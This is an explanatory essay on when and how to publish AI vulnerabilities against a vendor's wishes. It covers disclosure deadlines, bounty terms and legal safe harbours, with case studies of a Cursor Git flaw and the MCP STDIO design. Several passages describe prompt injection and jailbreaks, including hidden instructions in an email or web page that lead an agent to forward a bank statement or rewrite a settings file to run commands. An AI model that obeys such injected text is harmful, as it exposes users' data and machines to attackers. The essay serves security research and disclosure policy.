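# Publishing details of dangerous AI vulnerabilities against a vendor's wishes: the ethical case for and against, and what to redact

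## How flaws in AI systems are reported, fixed and made public

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do harm its makers or users did not intend to allow. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about such a flaw. The finder may be an academic, a hobbyist, an employee, a customer or a journalist. The vendor is the company or project that makes the system and could change it. Security researchers have argued over how to disclose vulnerabilities since the early 1990s. Most reports of flaws in AI systems now follow the customs they settled on, although those customs were developed for a different kind of product.

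Someone who finds a dangerous flaw has roughly four options. They can stay silent, which gives attackers no help but leaves users exposed if someone else finds the same flaw. They can issue a general warning, such as "don't let this assistant read email from strangers", which lets users protect themselves, though the vendor can easily deny a claim made without evidence. They can privately tell a regulator, who may have the power to press the vendor. Or they can publish every technical detail whether or not a fix exists, which security researchers call full disclosure. This lets anyone check the claim but also lets attackers use the flaw.

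Most finders begin by writing to the vendor. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. Choosing among the four courses becomes difficult when the vendor is slow, doesn't reply, or replies that the system is working as intended.

### Three kinds of flaw

A vendor can fix some flaws in an afternoon and can't fix others at all, so the case for withholding details until a fix is ready depends on whether one is possible and how long it would take.

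Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. For example, a chatbot's website might fail to check whose account a request comes from, so that one customer can read another's conversations by changing a number in the address bar. This bug doesn't involve the language model, and an engineer can fix it by correcting the check. Once the vendor updates its servers, the vulnerability is gone. If the faulty program runs on users' own machines, they remain at risk until they install the patch.

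Prompt injection is harder to fix. Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf, to sort an inbox. One of the emails contains a line telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. The model receives the owner's request and the email as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which instructions it should follow. The vendor can train the model to ignore such lines, filter incoming text, or make the agent ask before it sends anything. Each measure lowers the attacker's success rate without bringing it to zero. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, accounts for this in its Safety Bug Bounty, where a prompt injection qualifies for a reward only if it works at least half the time. An attacker who can send ten thousand emails could still do harm with a much lower success rate.

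A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model that refuses a direct question may answer it when a user presents the question as part of a story. When the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can block that wording, retrain the model, screen its answers with a second model or close the user's account, but the same request in other words may still work afterwards. If the vendor has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot impose these fixes on copies that people have downloaded. They can keep those copies and remove the safeguards. The vendor may publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one, along with any harmful capabilities it has.

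### From report to publication

The usual procedure was developed for ordinary bugs, so the leaking chatbot website is the easiest example. The finder writes to the vendor's security address or fills in a form. She names the product, lists the steps that reproduce the leak and usually includes a proof of concept, a demonstration that the vulnerability is real. Here, a screenshot showing messages from a second account of her own would be enough.

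Someone at the vendor then triages the report, checking that the leak is real, that it is a kind of flaw the vendor accepts, and that nobody has already reported it. The last check has become a burden. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports at 15 times their 2023 level, now that finders use AI agents to hunt for flaws and write them up. The vendor next rates the flaw's severity, commonly from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could reach it and how much damage would follow. Vendors and finders often disagree about this score, which determines how soon engineers start work and how much the finder earns.

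While engineers work on a fix, everyone who knows about the flaw may observe an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set time. If the fix will take weeks, the vendor may offer a mitigation, a step users can take to reduce their risk in the meantime, such as switching off a feature. Once there is a fix, the flaw may get a CVE number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw one name so that vendors, customers and security teams know they are discussing the same thing. The vendor publishes an advisory, a short notice of the affected versions and the remedy. OpenAI, for example, keeps a public page of its CVE entries, links them to its advisories and credits the people who found the flaws if they want credit.

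The finder's own account, often with full technical detail, is published last. By then, keeping the flaw secret may do little good, because an attacker can compare the old program with the patched one, work out the flaw, and build an exploit (working code or a working procedure that uses the vulnerability to do harm). Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have helped make this so quick that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume no delay between patch and exploitation.

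This procedure works poorly for jailbreaks. The person doing triage may reject the report because the vendor does not count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. If the vendor accepts it, it may never finish a fix, which would leave no obvious time for the vendor to publish an advisory or for the finder to go public.

### Deadlines

In the early years of the internet, finders in the United States mostly reported vulnerabilities to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. CERT/CC passed the reports to vendors privately and issued advisories once fixes existed. Many finders came to believe that vendors would delay repairs indefinitely unless they faced publicity. Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, let them post complete details, including exploit code. CERT/CC partly accommodated them in 2000 by setting a disclosure deadline of 45 days from the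 first report, after which it would publish even without a fix, though it allowed some exceptions.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies, started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline for vendors to fix the flaws it reported. It soon added a short grace period for vendors about to release a patch. From 2021 it followed a "90 + 30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it before the team published the details.

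On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich gives two main reasons. The first is that attackers with language models are more likely to find the same flaw independently, so each week of secrecy protects users less than it used to. The second is that a patch now reveals the flaw almost at once, so there is little point in withholding details after its release. The deadline is the same for severe and mild flaws, on the argument that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw.

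Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline to 30 days immediately would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that engineers would fix flaws with deadlines ahead of worse flaws without them, and that some companies would stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks even the gradual schedule goes too far. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, he predicts that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

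Some evidence supports the worry. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search other people's open-source software for flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. These figures show that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but not how many projects would miss a given deadline, because some of the unpatched flaws must have been reported recently.

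Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will aim to publish after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if not, or once a patch is out. It may add 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress, and it generally withholds full technical details for another 30 days after a patch. OpenAI, by contrast, sets no default deadline for the flaws it finds in other people's software.

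All of these deadlines concern conventional software. There is no common deadline for misbehaviour by the models themselves, though some evaluators have begun to write their own, including Transluce, which has a 60-day rule.

### Bounties and their terms

Some vendors run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reports of flaws. Others run disclosure programmes that don't pay but usually offer thanks and a promise not to sue. In return, both require the finder to accept the vendor's rules, which commonly cover publication.

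In the bounty terms it set on 7 May 2026, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they discover. But it asks them not to disclose a flaw's details, or even its existence, to any third party or the public until they have written confirmation from the company. On a plain reading, third parties include regulators. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the confirmation, so researchers who report a flaw to it have no equivalent of the 30 or 45 days it will give other vendors. OpenAI, in bounty terms from 2024 or earlier, also required details to stay confidential until its security team authorised their release, but it aimed to give that authorisation within 90 days.

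Both companies keep jailbreaks out of their public bounties. Anthropic gives a separate email address for them. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, and in July 2026 it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past all of its biological safety tests, to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), that agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. There is an obvious reason for secrecy about biological weapons, but because the agreement covered findings, a participant who came to think that the company was ignoring a serious weakness could not have given even a general warning without breaking it.

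Security researchers have long disliked such agreements, which deprive finders of credit and let vendors patch flaws without telling anyone, as TechTarget noted when OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023. Google has started to move towards openness. It will automatically publish any report submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more from its main reward programme, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. The rule therefore doesn't cover reports that Google never acts on.

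A finder who joins no programme must still accept the terms of service to get an account, which the vendor can close. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. A ban may be worse than a lawsuit for someone whose work is testing a company's models.

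### What 264 vendors offer

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied how AI companies in general treat reports of flaws. They identified 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in a directory of standard security files, on the big bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own site. They found policies for 168 companies. For the other 96, or 36% of the total, they could find no channel for reports, not even an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, gives the same percentages.

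The companies that make the models did better than average, with 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Model makers and other companies alike accepted reports of some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Eight of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, while ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection covered it. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, welcomed reports. Piao and colleagues suspect this is because the vendor's own property is at stake. These numbers are small, and the study's 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks represents only three companies.

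Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". OpenAI said model problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded behaviour that nobody could reproduce consistently. Bounties pay for discrete repairs, so it is reasonable to exclude problems that have no such repair, but less reasonable to offer no other way to report them. Misinformation and toxic or discriminatory output made up about two fifths of the publicly recorded incidents involving vendors in the study, yet few policies accept reports of them.

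Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that actively encourage AI reports, 29 that list AI products or flaws within an ordinary policy, 8 that take AI reports through a separate channel without reward |
| Silent | 115 | Vendors with a disclosure policy that does not address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no channel at all, 7 that refuse AI reports |

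The last group's name is a little misleading, because most of its members publish no address but have not refused anything. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, an AI code editor, had such a policy, yet the company had patched a flaw that let hidden instructions run code on a user's machine. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty, and the Gartner lists leave out the many small firms that build on other companies' models. Piao and colleagues believe those firms are further behind.

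### Legal protection

In late 2026, a finder who tests AI systems in good faith relies mostly on promises for legal protection. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation but does not define authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting security flaws without harm to individuals or the public. Bradbury (2022) reports in *Hacking the CFAA* that lawyers welcomed the policy but pointed out that it leaves the statute unchanged. A later administration could withdraw the policy, and it does not stop a company from suing.

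It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Showing that a chatbot will coach a user in self-harm is important, but it may not count as testing a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne (2026) responded in January with a safe harbour, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some of its terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Anthropic's own bounty terms include a safe harbour, but Anthropic alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith.

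*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states on advanced AI. Four of the bills are now law. They create no offence for researchers, but none of the ten includes a safe harbour for those who use an advanced model in authorised security work. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly, because developers with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks will have another reason to refuse a researcher's request.

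In Britain the equivalent law is the Computer Misuse Act. In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign welcomed the government's promise of reform in May 2026 as a turning point. But Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal defence that researchers had hoped for.

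Most of these protections cover testing a system and do less for someone who publishes the result. According to Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), a US federal judge in July ordered the deletion of published research on an iPhone exploit because it revealed trade secrets. A promise not to prosecute unauthorised access would have been no defence against that order.

### One report for many vendors

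A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on several others, so the person who finds it may need to notify half a dozen vendors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues for standard reports of AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version of that system.

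They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, government agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and sorted harms into incompatible categories. They found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had already published or was about to, although the people who handle reports called this essential for deciding which to deal with first.

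FLARE-AI is a single web form that accepts any kind of flaw. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be a crime merely to possess or send. If it does involve such material, the form ends and refers the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise the finder must give six answers, and a thorough report may fill up to 30 fields. The software turns the answers into a file in a standard format and suggests recipients based on the models the finder has named. The finder can keep the file or send it in one step to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases. By default the system stores nothing, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could target.

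Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes of the reporting form with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also does not produce filings for regulators. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, collects and checks software vulnerabilities discovered by AI models and passes them to vendors. Someone with a jailbreak to report would have no obvious place in it.

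## Cursor: full details published after seven months without a fix

On 14 July 2026 the security firm Mindgard published full details of a flaw in Cursor, the AI code editor made by Anysphere. Mindgard had reported the flaw seven months earlier and believed it was still unfixed. This was an ordinary software bug, so the main ethical question is how long a finder should wait for a vendor that has stopped answering.

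Programmers often download a stranger's project and open the folder in an editor such as Cursor to see what is inside. When Cursor opened a folder on Windows, it looked for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and its search included the folder itself. If the folder contained a malicious program with Git's name, Cursor ran it without asking. The program could then do anything the user could, such as copy source code or the keys to a company's servers.

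### From the first email to publication

According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the firm found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and reported it the same day to Cursor's email address for security reports. Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days. Mindgard heard nothing, asked three days later whether the message had arrived, and on 13 January posted on LinkedIn asking whom to contact. Two days later, Cursor's chief information security officer replied that an automated system should have invited Mindgard to the company's private bug bounty on HackerOne but had failed to. Mindgard joined and resubmitted the report.

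On 16 January the report came back marked out of scope and "informative", a label for reports that call for no action. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw, reopened the report and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details.

Cursor did not reply again. Mindgard asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote directly to Cursor's security chief on 17 March. HackerOne also contacted Cursor and got no update. On 1 June Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and it published six weeks later.

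Cursor's security team was working during these months. On 13 February, the company published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which another firm had reported and Cursor had fixed (The Hacker News, 2026). Three days later, Mindgard sent the first of its unanswered requests.

Mindgard waited 211 days. Under the 90-day deadline that Google's Project Zero applied at the time, the details would have come out in mid-March. But Project Zero tells a vendor the publication date at the start, and Mindgard's timeline doesn't show that it ever gave Cursor one. The timeline lists no messages between 1 April and 1 June, and the notice of 1 June went to HackerOne, which may have passed it on. Sending Cursor a publication date in January would have taken little effort and given someone at the company a reason to pick the report out of the queue.

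### The rules of a private bounty

Mindgard had also accepted some obligations by joining the private programme. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, in the version in force from 2019 until late July 2026, put private programmes under "strict non-disclosure by default" and advised anyone who intended to publish to stay out of them. As a last resort, the guidelines allowed a finder to publish a report if 180 days had passed and the vendor was unable or unwilling to give a timeline for disclosure. They did not specify whether this applied to private programmes. Mindgard published on the 180th day after its submission of 15 January, but it has not said that it chose the date because of this rule.

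Even on the strict reading, the obligation looks weak here. Mindgard had already emailed Cursor the same information, and joined the private bounty programme only because Cursor directed it there. If joining under those conditions bound a finder permanently, a vendor could suppress any report by moving it into a private programme and then not answering.

HackerOne has since tightened the rule. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, dated 27 July 2026, count the 180 days from a formal request to disclose, require the finder to follow up at least every 30 days, and allow the vendor's own policy to rule out publication. HackerOne does not connect the change with Cursor. If the new rule had applied, and Mindgard's message of 1 June had counted as a formal request, the earliest publication date would have been 28 November.

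### What Mindgard published and what it could have left out

Mindgard explained the cause of the flaw and demonstrated it harmlessly by renaming the Windows Calculator, putting it in a project folder and opening the folder in Cursor. A screenshot shows calculator windows piling up, because Cursor kept launching the program for as long as the project stayed open. Mindgard also included a line from a system log to prove that Cursor itself had launched the program. It suggested that companies set Windows to block the program from running inside project folders, and that individuals open unfamiliar projects only in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that they delete afterwards.

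Mindgard published no malicious code, but an attacker only had to replace the calculator with his own program. For many flaws, getting from the cause to a working exploit takes a lot of skilled work, so a finder can publish the cause and withhold the exploit. But in Cursor's case, one sentence explaining the cause also explains how to carry out the attack.

So the only redaction that could have mattered was to withhold the cause itself. Mindgard might have written that opening a stranger's project in Cursor on Windows could run hostile code, and that people should use a virtual machine until further notice. Individuals could have acted on that warning, but it would have been less useful to companies, whose administrators needed the program's name to write a narrow blocking rule. They could have blocked every program in every project folder, but developers build and run their own programs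 there. Users would also have lost the simplest precaution, which is to check the folder for a file of that name before opening the project. Cursor had already marked the report as needing no action, and could easily have dismissed such a warning.

The vague version would probably not have delayed attackers for long either. Programmers have known about this type of mistake for years. The Hacker News points to a 2020 flaw in another Git tool, which its finders also demonstrated with a renamed calculator. By early June 2026, another security firm, Cymulate, had also published *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026). The article described the same weakness in AI coding tools from GitHub, Google and OpenAI, and in Cursor's command-line tool, which is separate from the editor. Anyone who had read it and then saw a warning about opening folders in Cursor could have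 guessed the details and tested the guess in minutes.

The log line and the screenshot let outsiders check Mindgard's claim and were of little help to an attacker, so cutting them would have weakened the warning without protecting anyone. The only thing Mindgard might have done better is the timing. It could have published a bare warning in the spring, when Cursor had stopped replying and Cymulate had not yet published, and then the details in July. Even that would have been risky, since the hint might have been enough for a capable attacker.

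### Whether users could protect themselves

Mindgard said it published mainly so that users could make their own decisions about the risk. If it had stayed silent, it said, they would have kept working under "a false assumption of safety".

This argument has two parts. First, users who open a folder to read its code assume that doing so is safe, and they take risks they would not take if they knew better. A finder who knows the assumption is false but says nothing leaves them to keep taking those risks. Second, users who know about the flaw can protect themselves without Cursor's help by using a virtual machine, checking the folder before opening it, or switching to another editor. The information was therefore useful to them before a fix existed. It would have been much less useful if the flaw had been on Cursor's servers, where users can do little except close their accounts.

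At least one company's security team paused use of the editor when the news came out, according to a customer's post in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Nobody seems to have counted how many others did the same. Mindgard puts Cursor's users at more than seven million, and most of them do not have a security team that reads disclosures. A student who downloads a project for a class is exposed to the same attack as an engineer at a bank but is much less likely to hear of it. Attackers do follow such news, so publication protects people who are paying attention and may add to the danger for those who aren't. The argument that publication lets users protect themselves therefore depends on how widely the warning spreads. It spread fairly well here, because the press covered the story widely and the precautions were simple enough to repeat in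 a headline.

The argument that users deserved to know in July also counts against Mindgard, which had known since December that they were working under the same false assumption. Waiting was easy to defend while a fix seemed likely, because a fix would protect everybody, including people who never read the news. It was harder to defend by 1 April, when four messages had gone unanswered and HackerOne had got no further. The best remaining reason to wait until July was HackerOne's 180-day rule, which concerns the finder's obligations rather than users' safety.

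### Whether a silent vendor loses its claim to delay

Mindgard also argued that coordinated disclosure needs two parties. A finder who keeps a flaw secret leaves users exposed without their knowledge. This is justified because the vendor is supposed to be fixing the flaw in the meantime. If the vendor doesn't use that time, or won't say whether it is using it, the justification no longer holds and the finder is free to publish.

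This seems right as an answer to complaints from Cursor. A company that ignores requests for five months can't reasonably object that it needed longer. But the delay also protected users by keeping the flaw from attackers, and users weren't responsible for Cursor's failure to respond. Cursor could give up its own claim to more time, but not its users' claim. Mindgard still had to show that users would be better off knowing about the flaw, and Cursor's silence alone didn't show that.

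Silence is still evidence on that question, however. Each unanswered message made it less likely that a fix was coming soon, which reduced the value of waiting. The risk that someone else would find the flaw did not fall in the same way, and Cymulate's work shows that other people were looking in the same place. At some point, keeping users unaware of the flaw for another month can be expected to do more harm than good. The exact date is uncertain, but for a bug this simple it probably came before July.

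A finder can also misread silence, since a vendor may be rebuilding the faulty part but responding poorly to messages. Cursor had decided that the report was out of scope and had not told Mindgard. If it had said so in January, Mindgard would have known that no fix was coming, and the two could have argued about the decision in private.

### Cursor's defence

Cursor first told the news site Dark Reading only that "we are addressing this and will get back to Mindgard accordingly," as quoted in It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. It then explained its reasons in a longer statement to Dark Reading and in a post on its forum on 15 July, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026).

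Cursor says it shares responsibility for security with its customers, who choose which projects, prompts and outside tools to bring into the editor and have controls for managing that choice. Its bounty therefore generally excludes flaws that can do harm only if something malicious is already in the user's folder. It considered the practical risk small because the flaw affected only Windows, and only folders containing a program with exactly the right name. Customers who expect to handle hostile projects can turn on Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode, and a company can enforce the setting on all its machines. Cursor did admit that it had failed to tell Mindgard of its decision in good time, and said it was changing its process. It did not criticise Mindgard for publishing.

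This defence is stronger than the press coverage suggested. Developers who download a project usually run it, and an editor can't make a malicious program safe to run. Other vendors had judged the same weakness in similar ways. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, OpenAI closed their report on its Codex app as not applicable, and GitHub paid a bounty but lowered the severity and did not commit to a fix. Google accepted the flaw in its tool as valid but had not released a patch by the time the researchers published.

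In its reply, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard accepts that vendors and customers can share responsibility, provided that customers can see the decisions they are expected to make. Someone who opens a folder has decided to look at its contents, but Cursor ran a program as well, without warning them. Mindgard adds that the makers of several other Git tools had taken responsibility for fixing the same mistake, and that the fix was well known. It also argues that Cursor confused whether a flaw qualifies for a bounty with whether it needs fixing. A vendor may decide what its bounty pays for, but a flaw that earns no reward can still endanger customers.

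Mindgard objected that Cursor ships with Workspace Trust off, that restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for, and that a user who marks a folder as trusted is exposed again. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) had reported the first point ten months earlier, noting that Microsoft's VS Code, from which Cursor derives, has the same setting on by default. Mindgard also doubted that restricted mode would stop this flaw, because Cursor looked for Git so early in opening a project. That doubt was reasonable, since Kalendarov and colleagues found that in GitHub's tool the planted program ran before the user saw any question about trust.

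But Mindgard could have checked whether Workspace Trust worked by turning it on and opening its own test folder, and it reports no such test. This was an omission in a publication meant to help users protect themselves. Readers should have heard about Workspace Trust if it worked, since it was an easier precaution than a virtual machine, and they had even more need to know if it didn't, since Cursor's main piece of advice would then have been wrong.

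Mindgard's argument is stronger on the central question. Cursor is right that the malicious file must already be in the folder, but downloading a project can put it there. Kalendarov and colleagues had also shown that in Cursor's command-line tool, an attacker didn't need to supply the file in advance, because instructions hidden in text the AI agent read could get the agent to create it. Cursor had closed that report after eight days because it said such findings "lack an attack vector".

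### What Mindgard stood to gain

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so a dramatic story about a famous code editor is good advertising for the firm. Its disclosure opens with an invitation to readers who are about to launch an AI product, and Aaron Portnoy, who wrote it, says more than once that the industry needs the kind of specialised testing Mindgard provides. Portnoy also has long experience on the buying side of the business. He once ran the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from the people who find them and reports them to vendors.

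A commercial motive is a reason to check any claim that rests on the finder's word alone, but it does not make a report false, and companies with such motives fund a good deal of research that nobody else would do. HackerOne had reproduced the flaw, so its existence did not rest on Mindgard's word. Some of Mindgard's other claims are weaker. Its article says in one place that Cursor had released more than 197 new versions since the report, and further down says more than 70. It also speculates, without evidence, that Cursor's sale to SpaceX had made users' safety a lower priority. Mindgard told The Hacker News that the last version it had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April. Its statement that users had no fix therefore depended on a test 75 days old, and it had not tried version 3.11, which Cursor had released on 10 July.

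Publicity also rewards full disclosure in particular, because what Mindgard called "the nuclear option" attracts far more customers than a quiet fix with a line of credit in an advisory. Yet the seven-month wait is decent evidence of good faith, since a firm interested only in attention would probably have published in January, when the report first came back as out of scope. The untested version suggests that the firm was less careful with a claim that made the story stronger.

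### The fix

Exactly when Cursor repaired the flaw is unclear. The customer on the forum cited press reports in which a spokesperson said that the company had "addressed" it on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also put the patch shortly before publication. But in its post of 15 July, Cursor mentioned no repair and defended the old behaviour. The company did not add until August that the editor now finds Git at a fixed, checked location and refuses any copy inside the open folder. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

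If the July date is correct, Cursor had made a patch the day before Mindgard told the public that there was none, and Mindgard might have found it by testing the newest version for a few minutes. In that case, the article did not cause the fix. Cursor may have acted because it expected the article, since HackerOne had known of Mindgard's plan for six weeks, but no one at Cursor has said what prompted the change. Cursor did fix a problem that it had described as the customer's responsibility.

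Publication changed what customers could find out. On 17 July the security company VulnCheck, rather than Cursor, added the flaw to the public CVE catalogue. The entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), gave a severity of 8.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.7 on a newer one. As of 28 July it listed only version 3.2.16 as affected and named no version as safe. The customer who had written to the forum also had no official confirmation of a safe version, which their security team wanted from the vendor even though the customer's own tests suggested that the flaw was gone. Cursor eventually confirmed in the thread that it had changed the editor's behaviour, and accepted the criticism of how it had communicated.

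There are no reports of anyone using the flaw in an attack, before or after publication. On 17 July, only three days after Mindgard's article, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed but did not record any exploitation. Attacks on individual programmers can also go unnoticed, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that publication did no harm.

Cursor received another report on 20 July, about a flaw that let a project run commands before the user had said whether to trust it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that the company fixed this one in three days. It then closed the report as informative and published no advisory, so again Cursor did not tell customers that they needed to update.

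## Model Context Protocol: the vendor says the behaviour is intended

Cursor eventually changed the behaviour it had defended. In January 2026 the security firm OX Security took a similar complaint to Anthropic about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that Anthropic had created. Anthropic replied that the software was working as designed and did not change it. OX then had to decide how much to publish about behaviour that the vendor did not consider a flaw and that was built into dozens of other products.

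MCP is a standard for connecting AI assistants to tools and data. Without such a standard, a company that wanted its assistant to read the office calendar and search a customer database would need a developer to write a separate connection for each, and to start again if the company switched assistants. Under MCP, each tool comes with a small program, called an MCP server, that any assistant following the standard can use. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

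Some MCP servers run remotely and others on the user's own machine. For local servers, MCP has a connection method called STDIO, after "standard input/output", the channels through which programs on one machine exchange text. The assistant runs a command stored in its settings to start the server, then exchanges messages with it. Most developers don't write the code for this themselves but use MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), libraries of ready-made code in ten programming languages.

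OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objects that these libraries run whatever command the setting contains. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the user gets an error message, but only after the command has run. This does no harm on a laptop whose owner wrote the setting. But if a product lets outsiders write or alter the setting, they can run any command on the machine that hosts the product.

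### How outsiders reached the setting

OX found several products that did give outsiders access. LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows, has a settings page where users can add local tools, and the page did not require a login. Its makers intended people to run it on their own machines, but OX found 915 copies that anyone on the internet could reach. Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its servers also accepted requests for local ones. OX altered a request and ran a command on the company's live system.

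Flowise, another workflow builder, had guarded against this danger by allowing only a short list of commands. In a longer technical account, OX Security reports bypassing the list in one step, because a permitted program could launch others. The attack on the code editor Windsurf used prompt injection. A user copied an innocent-looking prompt from a hostile website, the site fed hidden instructions to the editor's AI agent, and the agent rewrote the settings file. The planted command then ran without the user's approval.

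OX says it ran commands on six live services in all. This proved the danger better than tests on its own machines would have, but unless the companies had agreed, it also came close to the unauthorised access that computer crime laws forbid.

The researchers also got a harmless test server listed in nine of eleven online directories of MCP servers. That is a separate weakness, because anyone who installs a program from a directory that doesn't check its entries is running a stranger's code, however the program starts. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite finds OX's work worth reading but notes that the technical finding is narrower than its headline suggests.

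### The reports and the replies

OX began its research in November 2025 and wrote to Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that launching a program was an explicit part of how STDIO works, adding that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. About a week after OX's first message, Anthropic changed the project's security notice to recommend that developers use STDIO adapters "with caution", but it repeatedly declined OX's requests to change the code. OX then told Anthropic that it intended to publish and, by OX's account, Anthropic "raised no objection". OX published its report on 15 April, 98 days after first contacting Anthropic.

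Meanwhile, OX sent more than 30 separate reports to projects that used the design. Several responded much as Anthropic had. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, said application developers must check any input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, replied that they were following the specification in starting a program. Google called the behaviour of its Gemini command-line tool a known issue and did not plan to fix it soon. Cursor said its users had to approve the change to the settings file. It made a similar shared-responsibility argument against Mindgard in July.

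### What the exposure figures count

OX's announcement speaks of 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

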